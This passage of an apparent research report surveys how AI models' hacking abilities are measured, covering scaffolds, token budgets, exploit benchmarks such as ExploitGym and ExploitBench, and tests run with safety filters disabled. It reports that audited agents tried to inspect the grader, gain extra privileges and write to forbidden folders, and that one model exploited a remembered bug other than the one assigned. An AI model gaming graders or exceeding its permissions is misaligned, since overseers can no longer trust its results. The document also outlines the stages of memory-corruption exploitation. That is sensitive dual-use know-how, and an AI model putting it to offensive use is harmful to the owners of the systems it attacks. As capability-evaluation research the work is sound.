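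In one example from mathematics, researchers had a 6-billion-parameter model write 100 solutions to each problem, and a second model, trained to spot correct solutions, picked the best. Together they beat a 175-billion-parameter model that answered directly. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much computing power to train, so the gain was equivalent to increasing training computing power at least 26-fold.

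Most of the methods in the survey improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would. Fine-tuning for them typically cost under 1% as much as the original training. Davidson and colleagues put the computing cost of training GPT-4 at around $50 million. At that price, five times the training compute would cost $250 million, while a fine-tuning run would typically cost at most about $500,000. But some methods make the model much more expensive to run, and one scaffold raises the cost by a factor of 100.

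The survey contains no hacking tasks. Davidson and colleagues took their numbers from other people's papers and say they don't have high confidence in any single estimate. An improvement can also be narrow, so a gain of 26 on mathematics problems doesn't make the small model as good as the large one on other tasks. Their estimates are best read as evidence that cheap improvements can be large, and the InterCode results suggest this holds for at least some hacking tasks.

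### What longer budgets added in 2026

Until late 2025, giving an agent more tokens on a cyber task mostly raised the cost without improving results, because models lost track of what they had done or failed to recover from mistakes. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, found that this had changed. AISI and Irregular each ran part of their private test suites on older and newer models, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. Success rates kept rising as the budget grew. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget increased from 10 to 50 million tokens.

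AISI found that each doubling of the token budget adds roughly the same number of points, so each additional point costs more than the last. Even at the limit of 50 million tokens, a run cost about $10 on average and never more than $60.

The effect also appears in a model's time horizon, the length of the longest tasks it can handle, measured by how long they take a human expert. The first two rows below are from AISI's *More compute, more capability* and give time horizons at an 80% success rate. The third gives one at a 50% success rate and is from the research firm Lyptus, as reported in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

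| Model | Token budget | Time horizon | Equivalent progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| One recent model | 2.5 million → 50 million | 40 minutes → 4 hours | about 12 months |
| The best models | 2.5 million → 50 million | 2 hours → 14 hours | about 13 months |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 2 million → 10 million | 3.1 hours → 10.5 hours | about 10 months |

The last column is based on the doubling times that the two organisations measured at small budgets. Time horizons doubled every 4.7 months in AISI's measurements and every 5.7 months in Lyptus's. Going from 40 minutes to 4 hours takes about 2.6 doublings, or 12 months at AISI's rate. Raising the budget twentyfold therefore gives a tester roughly the result that the small budget would give a year later. The 14 hours are an extrapolation, because the longest task in AISI's suite takes a human 12 hours.

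Not every model gains much from a larger budget. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that a much larger token budget barely raised the success rate of an anonymous "Model E", even though the model had reached its token limit in about 81% of its failed Cybench tasks. Kassianik and colleagues found that more money and tokens raised Cybench scores by very different amounts for different models, and that extra spending brought no meaningful improvement in their defensive log exercise.

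Testers can check whether the token budget limited a model's score by running each task once with a large budget and recording how many tokens the model had used when it succeeded. They can then calculate the score for any smaller budget. If the score is still rising as the budget reaches its maximum, it is a lower bound. If it levelled off long before, more tokens in the same scaffold probably won't help.

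It is less clear whether a tester should spend a fixed number of tokens on one long attempt or on several short ones. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on tasks outside security. Ten short attempts solved 72% of the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench, while one long attempt with the same total budget solved 66%. The short attempts did better only once the total reached 5 to 10 million tokens, and the newest models gained least from short attempts. The comparison did not include AISI's cyber runs.

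### Old models in new setups

An old model's scores can rise after release through bigger budgets or better scaffolds. Bigger budgets seem to help old models less than new ones. In the March test, AISI and Irregular gave older and newer models the same large budgets, and the older models gained less. In McFadyen and colleagues' data on The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving early, apparently because it lacked the skill for the next steps.

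Recent hacking tests that put an old model into a new scaffold are hard to find, so most of the evidence comes from other fields. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, collects GPT-4o results on software engineering tasks that range from 23.2% to 38.8% depending on the scaffold. More elaborate scaffolds were not reliably better. *Self-Harness* (2026) let models rewrite their own scaffolds with the same tools and budget. Scores rose for all nine combinations of model and benchmark, including on tasks not used in the rewriting. The open-weight model GLM-5 went from 44.4% to 85.0% on AppWorld, a test of agents that operate everyday apps.

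In hacking, the scaffold matters most on hard tasks. *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (2026) compared four scaffolds on 33 Cybench challenges. On the very easy challenges, the two best scaffolds each solved six out of seven. One scaffold solved nothing in the two hardest tiers, and all four failed on 16 challenges. A fifth scaffold did no better than average overall but solved one challenge that the other four had failed. Each had a single attempt, so luck may have played a part. Still, an attacker who can run all five will solve more challenges than any one scaffold's score suggests.

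Newer models seem to need less help from a scaffold. *GPT-5 at CTFs* (Reworr, Petrov and Volkov, 2025) reports on GPT-5's results in live competitions with new challenges it couldn't have memorised. The researchers pasted the tasks into ChatGPT with a prompt of a few sentences, or used OpenAI's coding tool Codex. When an answer was wrong, they showed the model the error message. GPT-5 came 25th of 368 teams in one of the year's hardest events. *Cochise* (2026), which describes a scaffold for penetration testing, discusses whether special security scaffolds are only a stopgap until models can organise long attacks themselves. It cites earlier work in which added structure helped smaller models attack several machines.

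So the part of the gap due to scaffolds may be shrinking with each generation while the part due to budgets grows. A RAND study shows both effects but can't separate them. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) retested hacking challenges that people had almost never solved with the help of 2025 chatbots, even when given eight hours. Claude Code, a coding agent, solved each one in under an hour with simple prompts, for less than $20 in total. But the models were also newer (Sonnet and Opus 4.6), so the study doesn't show what a 2025 model would have done in the same agent.

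### When one setup for everything creates a false lag

Testers often run every subskill in the same scaffold with the same budget. It seems fair, but the subskills don't need the same things.

The InterCode results by category show the gains that better elicitation can produce. The first column is GPT-4 in the loop used by InterCode's creators, and the second is Palisade's final setup.

| Category | 2023 | 2024 |
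|---|---|---|
| General skills | 20 of 33 | 29 of 29 |
| Reverse engineering | 7 of 27 | 25 of 26 |
| Cryptography | 4 of 19 | 14 of 15 |
| Forensics | 7 of 15 | 10 of 12 |
| Binary exploitation | 0 of 4 | 1 of 1 |
| Web exploitation | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

In 2023 reverse engineering seemed to lag general skills by 35 points, but by the end of 2024 the gap was 4 points. Newer models account for part of this, but the simple loop probably hurt reverse engineering more than general skills, because disassembled code is long and the agent saw only the first few hundred characters of each result. The table doesn't support any conclusion about binary exploitation, because only one task was left.

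Binary exploitation probably depends on tools more than most subskills do. To overwrite the address that a function returns to, an attacker needs to know exactly how many bytes lie between it and the buffer that overflows. The compiler sets this distance, so the source code doesn't reliably show it. A model can measure it with a debugger, but otherwise has to guess or write its own tool. Attacking a website's database takes little more than a program that sends web requests, which almost any terminal has.

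The best-known evidence comes from Project Naptime, a 2024 scaffold from Google's security team Project Zero. It gave models a debugger and other tools, and Turtayev and colleagues report that it raised scores on Meta's CyberSecEval 2 from 5% to 100% for buffer overflows and from 24% to 76% for advanced memory corruption. Naptime also allowed several attempts, so the tools account for only part of the gain. By contrast, Palisade's own agents did better than EnIGMA's without any interactive tools, and adding extra software packages helped them solve only three more tasks. But those tasks were high school puzzles, and almost none involved binary exploitation.

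Differences in token budget can make models' hacking skills appear to lag their coding skills, even when the tools are the same. AISI's standard tests cap cyber tasks at 2.5 million tokens, while McFadyen and colleagues estimate that testers of SWE-Bench Pro, a set of real coding tasks, typically allow up to about 16 million. AISI acknowledges that its cap and simple scaffold understate what models can do, but keeps them so that it can compare new scores with old ones.

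AISI gives the example of a hypothetical model that goes from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million, or about 5.4 points per doubling. Going from 2.5 to 16 million tokens takes about 2.7 doublings, so for such a model the smaller cyber budget would create a false lag of roughly 14 points.

Raising token budgets further adds little to coding scores. McFadyen and colleagues nearly doubled the usual maximum budget on SWE-Bench Pro and gained 0.3 points. On Terminal-Bench, going from 7.3 to 10 million tokens added 1.3 points. But on AISI's 71 capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. AISI found that going from 1 to 10 million tokens also raised coding performance, by about 25%, but testers of coding skill had raised their budgets earlier than testers of hacking skill.

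Equal budgets don't fully solve the problem either. AISI found that the tokens an agent needs grow with the time a human would need. A task that takes a human a minute needs thousands of tokens, an hour-long task needs millions and a week-long task needs billions. The same token cap for every task therefore cuts off the longest ones first. A full exploit can take an expert days, and a typical benchmark coding task probably takes less, so the cap will lower exploit scores more. The fairest comparison uses exploit and coding tasks that take humans a similar amount of time, or raises the budget for both until scores stop improving.

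A small token budget can't explain every weak result, because some newer models hardly need a large one for short tasks. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest tasks in AISI's suite with only 2.5 million tokens. A model that fails similar tasks at that budget is behind them in skill or efficiency.

### Margins for gains that haven't happened yet

Developers have to choose safeguards before they know what others will be able to get a model to do. Davidson and colleagues suggested a safety buffer, in which protective measures start at a lower level of ability than the one considered dangerous. OpenAI did something similar with GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. Its safety report on the model says the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High level for cybersecurity, but OpenAI treated it as High and switched on the matching safeguards.

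This avoids having to predict the gain in points, which is hard. Suppose a tester had measured GPT-4o on InterCode with the old loop and found 30%. They would have set a margin of 20 points based on ten measured retries, or 67 points using the formula for independent attempts. Palisade's better setup gained 62 points. The margin from measured retries would have been far too low. The formula's margin would have been nearly right, but only by accident, since the gain came mostly from the scaffold.

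A margin measured in months has similar problems. If a developer had tested a model in early 2026 at 2.5 million tokens and allowed for six months of progress, the margin would have covered about half of the gain from raising the budget to 50 million. The gap is also widening, since AISI's trend in time horizons for models released over the past year is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A margin that was large enough for one model may therefore be too small for its successor.

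Much of this margin is unnecessary, though, because a developer can test at 50 million tokens for about $10 a run instead of guessing. Wei and colleagues recommend raising the number of attempts and rounds until the score stops rising, and publishing evidence that it has stopped. The margin then has to cover only methods nobody has tried yet, such as a better scaffold or a new kind of fine-tuning.

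Testers also need a rule for when to stop spending. AISI and Irregular divide the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. This cost per success is high at very small budgets because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra tokens go mostly into runs that have already gone wrong. The budget with the lowest cost per success is sensible for tracking a model's typical performance but too small for finding its maximum, because a few hard tasks are solved only with far larger budgets.

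To catch gains from methods nobody has tried yet, developers have to test again after release. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) looked at the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The frameworks already call for strong scaffolds, but new assessments are mostly triggered by training events, such as a finished training run or a jump in effective compute. If someone publishes a scaffold that improves a model as much as five times the training compute would, there is no training event, so the old score may stand. The frameworks treat such gains as an open problem.

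The margin probably needs to be widest for long attacks. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* found that GPT-5.2-Codex did well on separate problems in vulnerability research and exploitation but couldn't carry out a full operation with many stages. It failed to put techniques in order and to change course when something went wrong. A good scaffold can do part of that work, and Irregular added that other scaffolds might be needed to find the model's real limit.

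## Binary exploitation with safeguards disabled

Better scaffolds and larger budgets raised hacking scores a lot, but the tests that showed this contained almost no binary exploitation. According to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), no public exploit benchmark was hard enough to measure Claude Mythos Preview's abilities when Anthropic released it in April 2026. By the end of May there were two that were, ExploitGym and ExploitBench, and most models did badly on both.

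ExploitGym tested the OpenAI and Anthropic models with their filters off, so filters can't explain those models' low scores. Either the models lacked the skill, or caution learned in training still held them back.

### From a crash to control

An attacker who exploits a memory error usually goes through four stages:

1. Trigger the bug. The attacker finds an input that makes the program run the faulty code and misbehave, often by crashing.
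2. Build an exploit primitive. A crash is an accident, and the attacker has to turn it into something repeatable, such as reading a few bytes past the end of an array.
3. Widen the primitive. Reading or writing a few nearby bytes is rarely enough, so the attacker uses one limited power to gain a larger one, until any part of the program's memory is within reach.
4. Take control. The attacker uses that access to make the program run code of the attacker's choice.

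Programmers do something like the first stage whenever they reproduce a bug report, but they seldom need the reasoning behind the other three. An exploit depends completely on which objects sit next to each other in memory. Programmers can mostly ignore this because programming languages handle it and correct programs never depend on it. The source code doesn't show the layout, which can change with the next version of the program.

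Exploits also give poorer feedback than software tests. A failed test usually identifies the function and the wrong value, but a failed exploit tends to end in a crash, which may mean that the idea was wrong or that one number was off. The stages depend on each other, so a wrong assumption about memory in the second stage can make the fourth fail many steps later.

Unlike an ordinary coding task, exploitation also requires getting past defences designed to stop it. Operating systems load code and data at random addresses, so an attacker must find out where a piece of code is before jumping to it. Compilers can add a secret value to the stack, the memory that holds a function's local data, and a check that stops the program if the value has changed. V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, keeps its objects in a sandbox so that an attacker who corrupts one still can't touch the rest of the process.

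*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) follows GPT-5.4 through every stage of exploiting one V8 bug. The starting input crashed only a special debugging build of the engine. In the normal build it produced a harmless error message, so a less persistent tester might have concluded there was nothing to exploit. GPT-5.4 worked out that the object's type mattered, not its value, and used this to read memory that should have been off limits. It gradually widened that access until it could make the engine launch another program. A fuzzer, a tool that feeds random inputs to software, had found the bug in October 2025, after the model's knowledge cutoff. The test had several of the browser's defences switched off, and GPT-5.4 failed when Wang and colleagues switched them back on.

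### ExploitGym

ExploitGym has 898 known and patched bugs. Of these, 520 are in ordinary user programs from 161 projects, such as the video tool FFmpeg, 185 are in V8, and 193 are in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The agent gets the source code, the compiled program, a description of the bug and an input that triggers it, but not the patch. It therefore doesn't have to find or trigger the bug itself. It then attacks a copy of the program on a separate machine, where it can reach a flag only by gaining unauthorised code execution.

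To score, an agent must capture the flag by exploiting the bug it was given. An AI judge reads the run to check that the agent didn't use an easier bug instead. When Wang and colleagues compared two judges with human experts on 58 runs, GPT-5.5 agreed with the experts on all of them and Opus 4.6 on 56. In both of its mistakes, Opus 4.6 credited an exploit of an unrelated bug. Opus 4.6 was the only judge for its own runs and those of Mythos Preview, which may have helped those two models very slightly.

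Each model had one two-hour attempt per bug, with the defences off, in a standard coding agent such as Claude Code or Codex. The last column shows how many bugs the model could still exploit when Wang and colleagues repeated the successful tasks with standard defences on.

| Model | User programs (520) | V8 (185) | Linux kernel (193) | Total (898) | With defences on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 | 38 | 12 | 157 (17.5%) | 45 |
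| GPT-5.5 | 71 | 27 | 22 | 120 (13.4%) | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 | 15 | 1 | 54 (6.0%) | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 15 (1.7%) | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 | 2 | 0 | 12 (1.3%) | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 (0.8%) | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 (0.4%) | 0 |

The best models exploited V8 bugs about as often as bugs in user programs, although Wang and colleagues call V8 substantially harder. Mythos Preview exploited 21% of the bugs in each group, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 did slightly better on V8, and only the weaker models did worse on it.

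The kernel was clearly harder for every model except GPT-5.5, which exploited 11% of the kernel bugs and 14% of those in user programs. All running processes share the kernel's memory, so its layout is hard to predict. Many kernel bugs also depend on two events happening in a particular order, which the attacker can't fully control. A crash also leaves little information. Wang and colleagues consider kernel exploits an especially strong sign of advanced skill.

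Requiring agents to use the given bug widens the gap between the two models. Mythos Preview captured 226 flags and GPT-5.5 captured 210, but the totals fall to 157 and 120 without the flags they captured some other way. In most of those cases, the agent found a more useful flaw while studying the given one. Sometimes it decided the given bug was a dead end and searched the program for another. The higher counts seem more relevant to how dangerous a model is, while the lower counts better measure whether it can turn a particular bug into an exploit.

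The defences stopped most exploits. Mythos Preview still exploited 45 of its 157 bugs (29%), GPT-5.5 exploited 21 of its 120, and the four weakest models exploited none. Mythos Preview's 45 bugs are 5% of the benchmark. The true share may be a little higher, since Wang and colleagues repeated only the tasks that a model had already solved.

### Six hours instead of two

The time limit ended 36% of GPT-5.5's runs and 24% of Mythos Preview's, so both might have done better with more time. To test this, Wang and colleagues gave Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 six hours per bug, but left out the other models because of the cost.

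Opus 4.6 reached about 15 exploits in the first half hour and made almost no progress in the next five and a half hours. Mythos Preview's count was still rising at six hours. Its score of 157 therefore understates what it could do, while Opus 4.6's score of 15 seems to be close to its limit in that setup.

Together, the models exploited 190 different bugs in the two-hour runs, and 239 with the six-hour runs included. Nearly all of the extra 49 presumably came from Mythos Preview, though some may be due to the luck of another attempt. The total of 239 is only about 41% of the 584 bugs that Epoch AI estimates a perfect attacker could exploit.

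The models also solved different bugs. In the two-hour runs, 56 bugs were solved only by Mythos Preview and 26 only by GPT-5.5. An attacker with access to both would have solved clearly more bugs than either model did alone.

### The refusals in ExploitGym

Even with the filters off, Wang and colleagues counted 36 refusals by GPT-5.4 and 23 by GLM-5.1, an open-weight model. Counting every refusal first as a failure and then as a success gives lower and upper bounds that show how much the refusals could change the results.

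| Model | Refusals | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 36 | 6.0% | 10.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 23 | 0.4% | 3.0% |

Even if GPT-5.4 had exploited every bug it refused to work on, it would have scored 10.0%, far below Mythos Preview's 17.5%. The refusals probably had a much smaller effect. GPT-5.4 succeeded on 6.3% of the tasks it didn't refuse, and at that rate the 36 refused tasks would have added about two exploits.

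The refusal count may be too low, however. Wang and colleagues don't describe how they searched for refusals, and phrase searches in other studies have missed many. They also don't report counts for the other models.

Runs that end early are harder to interpret. Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped after deciding that the bug couldn't be exploited. Opus 4.7 averaged 14 minutes and 54 model calls per task, compared with 67 minutes and 286 calls for the older Opus 4.6, and exploited fewer than half as many bugs. Wang and colleagues had noticed that Opus 4.7 tended to stop early, so they ran it below the maximum effort setting. Gemini 3.1 Pro ran for about 76 minutes per task.

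Some of those verdicts were surely right, because about a third of the bugs probably can't lead to code execution. Wang and colleagues don't report how often Opus 4.7 gave up on one of the 190 bugs that at least one model exploited.

Testing the public product, which has OpenAI's default filters on, would have revealed little of GPT-5.5's hacking ability. In a separate run, these filters blocked the model before its first tool call in 88.2% of cases. In the rest, it got through 4.4 requests on average and was still exploring the target when it stopped. It made no progress towards an exploit in any run with the filters on, but exploited 120 bugs with them off.

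### ExploitBench

ExploitGym gives no credit for partial progress, so a model that did nothing and a model that nearly succeeded both score zero. Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, set out to measure how far a model gets before it fails. They took 41 bugs in V8 and split the path to code execution into 16 capabilities, which they grouped into five levels:

- reaching the faulty code (2 capabilities)
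- triggering the bug (3)
- building primitives that work inside V8's sandbox (4)
- building general primitives that reach the rest of the process (5)
- redirecting the program and running code of the agent's choice (2)

A grader built into the engine checks each of them automatically. For example, to test whether an agent can read a chosen piece of memory, the grader puts a random number there and checks whether the agent can return it. It does this three times with a different memory layout each time, so an address copied from an old write-up won't work.

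The agent gets the patch as well as the source code, which makes the first level easy. The sandbox and the other defences stay on. Lee and Brumley tested nine models with three attempts per bug and 300 turns per attempt, and credited a model with everything it achieved in any of the three. They limited turns rather than time because providers' speeds differ so much that a time limit would partly measure server speed.

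| Model | Triggered the bug | Primitive inside the sandbox | General primitive | Code execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
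| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every model reached the faulty code on at least 38 of the 41 bugs. The weakest four triggered some bugs but rarely built an exploit primitive. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 each built primitives for 10 to 16 bugs but almost never escaped the sandbox. Mythos Preview escaped it on 21 bugs and reached code execution on 18 of those.

The public models' success depended heavily on the kind of bug. They did best on bugs where V8 confuses one data type with another while handling WebAssembly, a compact code format for browsers. Lee and Brumley think these are easier because the relevant code is small and self-contained. Bugs in V8's optimising compiler require an agent to follow code through several rounds of rewriting, and the timing of each round also affects the outcome. Mythos Preview succeeded on both kinds.

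### Coaching and the makers' own tools

The results in the table come from the first of three test arms, in which every model ran in the same plain scaffold. In the second arm, the scaffold also nudged the model during the run, much as AutoNudge did in Anthropic's tests, and if the model went 50 turns without a submission, reminded it to submit what it had. In the third arm, GPT-5.5 ran in OpenAI's Codex tool.

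With coaching, GPT-5.5 built primitives inside the sandbox on 22 bugs instead of 13, so the plain scaffold had clearly understated its ability at that middle step of the ladder. It still didn't reach code execution. Gemini 3.1 Pro did much worse with coaching, partly because its connection to the provider failed about three times as often. Opus 4.7 stayed at 12 bugs, and Mythos Preview's code executions fell from 18 to 16.

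With Codex, GPT-5.5 reached code execution on one bug, for $17.80. That was the only full exploit by any public model in the study. In the plain scaffold, GPT-5.5 had come within one capability of a full exploit on the same bug. Codex also cut the average cost of a run from $51 to $10. Combining coached and uncoached runs, Cheng and colleagues credit Mythos Preview with code execution on 21 bugs. They report that the only other model with code execution on the public leaderboard reached it on 2, using a proprietary scaffold.

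Mythos Preview exploited 18 of 41 V8 bugs in ExploitBench, but only 17 of 185 in ExploitGym with the defences on. ExploitBench gives the agent the patch and three attempts. Its bugs were also more promising from the start, since Google offers a $10,000 reward for a working exploit of each one. Many of ExploitGym's V8 bugs come from automated fuzzing, and Wang and colleagues note that such crashes are often harder to exploit. The same model can therefore score 9% or 44% on exploiting V8 with its sandbox on, depending on which bugs the testers chose and what information they gave it.

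### Whether the public models ran with filters on

Lee and Brumley say they used the eight public models through the companies' general programming interfaces. They don't mention switching off any filter and give no count of refusals. Their automatic audit covered 615 runs and looked for standard refusal phrases, but none of its 21 serious findings was a refusal. All 21 concerned agents that had tried to inspect the grader, gain extra privileges or write to a forbidden folder.

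Accounts also differ on who ran the Claude models. Lee and Brumley write that Anthropic provided only credits and had no part in the measurements. Cheng and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, write that the company ran all the Claude models and gave the transcripts to the benchmark's creators, who verified them. If Anthropic ran the models, it could have done so without filters.

Judging by the scores, filters don't seem to have interfered much on ExploitBench. With default filters on, GPT-5.5 made no progress on ExploitGym, but on ExploitBench it triggered 27 bugs and built primitives on 13. Opus 4.7 reproduced few of the CyberGym bugs with its safeguards on, but on ExploitBench it triggered 24 of 41. Perhaps the testers' accounts had special access, or the filters didn't recognise the benchmark's prompts.

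A filter could still have cut some runs short later on, but this seems unlikely. The public models that built sandbox primitives needed about 140 to 190 turns on average to get the first one, and this work is already plainly offensive. A filter would have had to allow all of it and then block the agent just before it left the sandbox. Only a log of provider blocks could rule that out.

The question matters more for later models, because Claude Fable 5's filter flagged nearly every ExploitBench run.

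### Firefox and two very good bugs

In Anthropic's Firefox 147 test, a model tries to turn known crashes into exploits, earning half a point for a controlled crash and a full point for code execution. The results show the same gap between partial and full success, and how much a high score can depend on a few bugs. The results below come from *Section 3*, which lists the values from Anthropic's charts.

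| Model | Partial or full success | Full code execution | Partial or full, best two bugs removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 84.0% | 72.4% | 85.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.2% | 0.8% | 7.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.4% | about 0% | 12.0% |

When Anthropic removed the two bugs that almost all successful runs had used, Mythos Preview's rate of full code execution fell from 72.4% to 4.4%. Its overall success rate did not change, because it could still get partial control from almost any starting point.

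Part of the skill is recognising a good bug, and Mythos Preview was excellent at that. Its attempts settled on the same two bugs even when the prompt pointed it to a different crash first. It could also turn four different bugs into code execution, while Opus 4.6 managed one, unreliably. But because Mythos Preview's attempts relied on the same two bugs, 72.4% is a poor estimate of how often it could exploit an arbitrary Firefox bug. The same is true of Mythos 5.1's 98.0% if that model also relied on those two bugs.

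### Scores since May

Scores on both benchmarks rose quickly over the summer. The figures below come from *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of the model. OpenAI ran its own models without production safeguards, and the ExploitGym scores for Anthropic's strongest models come from Mythos, not the filtered Fable versions.

| Test | Claude Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
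|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym | 22.0% | 28.4% | 30.4% | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| ExploitBench | 70% | not given | not given | 78.5% | 100% |
| 20 V8 bugs from June to August 2026 | not given | not given | not given | 5.5% | 39.0% |

The scores in the first row aren't directly comparable with those from May. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the company used a revised version of ExploitGym with 869 tasks, in which agents stay offline and can't install packages. OpenAI also replaced the time limit for its own models with a token cap, although it says the models are fast enough for this to matter little. The offline rule should lower scores and the extra time should raise them. Still, the jump from 17.5% for the best model in May to 42.4% in September is too large for those changes to explain much of it.

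The ExploitBench scores for Astra and Mythos 5.1 can't be used to tell which model is better, because OpenAI and Anthropic calculated them differently. OpenAI gave each model five attempts per bug and full credit if any attempt reached code execution, and Astra scored 100%. Anthropic reports the average number of capabilities per attempt, which was 12.61 of 16, or 79%, for Mythos 5.1.

Astra may also have known some of the answers. In one task, it received the description and patch of a 2023 bug and failed to exploit it. It then remembered a different V8 vulnerability from 2024 that also affected that version of the engine, and used it to run its own code. The ExploitGym judge would have rejected this, but ExploitBench's automatic checks don't test which bug an agent used. Lee and Brumley had argued that their randomised checks don't reward memorisation. The checks do stop an agent from reusing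 old addresses, but it can still recall another weakness in old software.

Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview built an almost perfectly reliable exploit for the same 2023 bug, although the publicly known ones worked only some of the time. Lee had once discussed the same plan with the original exploit's developer, and they had dismissed it as too complicated. He writes that no public information existed on this technique. So on a single benchmark, one model can rely on recall to get around a bug while another finds something new.

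Because of the contamination, OpenAI built a fresh set of 20 serious V8 bugs that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra succeeded 39.0% of the time and also found and used two previously unknown bugs. That rate is much lower than 100%, but the fresh set is also harder. The agent has to reach code execution in official Chrome releases as well as in V8, and some of the bugs may not allow it.

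GPT-5.6 Sol's 5.5% on the fresh set also needs correcting. OpenAI says the benchmark's 300-turn limit held the model back, and that it scored 11.5% when it ran into fewer limits. In May, Lee and Brumley found that failed runs didn't cluster at this limit and concluded that more turns wouldn't help the public models. By September, that was no longer true of the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol.

Opus 5's SRE-Bench score in OpenAI's table could also mislead. SRE-Bench tests reverse engineering of compiled programs. Astra solved 88.0% of its tasks in one attempt, GPT-5.6 Sol 55.9% and Opus 5 12.5%. Opus 5 was much closer to Sol on the two exploit benchmarks. OpenAI doesn't say whether Anthropic's safeguards were on for the SRE-Bench runs, so some of the gap between Opus 5 and Sol may come from blocked requests.

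OpenAI says that the released version of Astra refuses to write even a proof-of-concept exploit.

### Missing skill or leftover reluctance

The effect of refusals is easiest to estimate for GPT-5.4, because Wang and colleagues counted them. GPT-5.4 exploited 103 fewer bugs than Mythos Preview. Its 36 refusals could account for at most about a third of that difference, and probably account for around two bugs. If reluctance explained the rest, GPT-5.4 would have had to hold back without refusing on at least 67 more bugs it could have exploited, while averaging 104 minutes and 444 model calls per task. That is implausible, given that it wrote 54 working exploits.

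Opus 4.6 didn't look reluctant either. It made almost as many model calls per task as Mythos Preview (286 versus 289) but exploited only a tenth as many bugs. Four more hours barely improved its results. On Firefox, it often gained partial control but failed to complete the exploit.

GPT-5.5 almost never got out of V8's sandbox in ExploitBench, but it was clearly willing to finish an exploit, since it wrote 120 complete ones in ExploitGym, 27 of them for V8. Its willingness matters because a model that built primitives willingly but hesitated as the work came closer to a weapon would show the same drop on the ladder as one that lacked the skill.

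The runs with defences on are even better evidence. Wang and colleagues repeated the tasks with the same models and changed only the defences. GPT-5.4's V8 exploits fell from 15 to zero and GPT-5.5's from 27 to 3. The request was just as offensive as before, so the models had no obvious reason to refuse more often. The drop came from the models lacking the skill to exploit the harder targets.

Opus 4.7 is the exception. Anthropic had tried to reduce its cyber skills during training, and on ExploitGym it gave up quickly and did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.6. It may well have missed some exploits because of reluctance or a learned habit of declaring bugs harmless. But matching Opus 4.6 would have added only eight exploits, less than one percentage point. On ExploitBench, coaching it to continue led to a sandbox escape on only one bug.

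Weak elicitation probably lowers scores more than reluctance does, at least for the stronger models. ExploitGym gave models one two-hour attempt and no specialised exploitation tools, and Wang and colleagues list both limits as reasons why their scores may be too low. Mythos Preview was still improving at six hours. Neither extra time nor coaching gave the weaker models more than a handful of full exploits.

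So the early weakness was mostly missing skill, although Wang and colleagues did not test helpful-only versions of the models.

Exploitation skill also doesn't simply follow from programming skill. On DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark in OpenAI's table, GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra scored between 72.7% and 74.1%, but on ExploitGym they ranged from 22.0% for Opus 5 to 42.4% for Astra. Opus 5 also beat Sol by 15 points on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0 but trailed it by 8 on ExploitGym. Anthropic says it gave Opus 5 no specific cyber training, which may partly explain its lower ExploitGym score. Remaining refusals may also have lowered it, and the published scores don't show how much each contributes.

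## Skills that still lag in late 2026: evasion, hardened targets and long attacks

In May 2026 most models failed at writing exploits. By September GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every attempt at one set of exploitation tasks, in tests that Irregular ran with OpenAI. But it was hardly better than GPT-5.6 Sol at evasion, and both failed against some of the same targets.

### Irregular's tests of GPT-6 Astra

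Irregular used three suites. Its Atomic Challenges are 22 short, well-defined tasks. CyScenarioBench tests whether a model can carry out a whole attack, including recovering from its own mistakes. FrontierCyber has 226 challenges on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware, with no planted flaws. Irregular sorted these into tiers by expected difficulty.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
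| Atomic: network attack | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic: vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% |
| Atomic: evasion | 51% | 52% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
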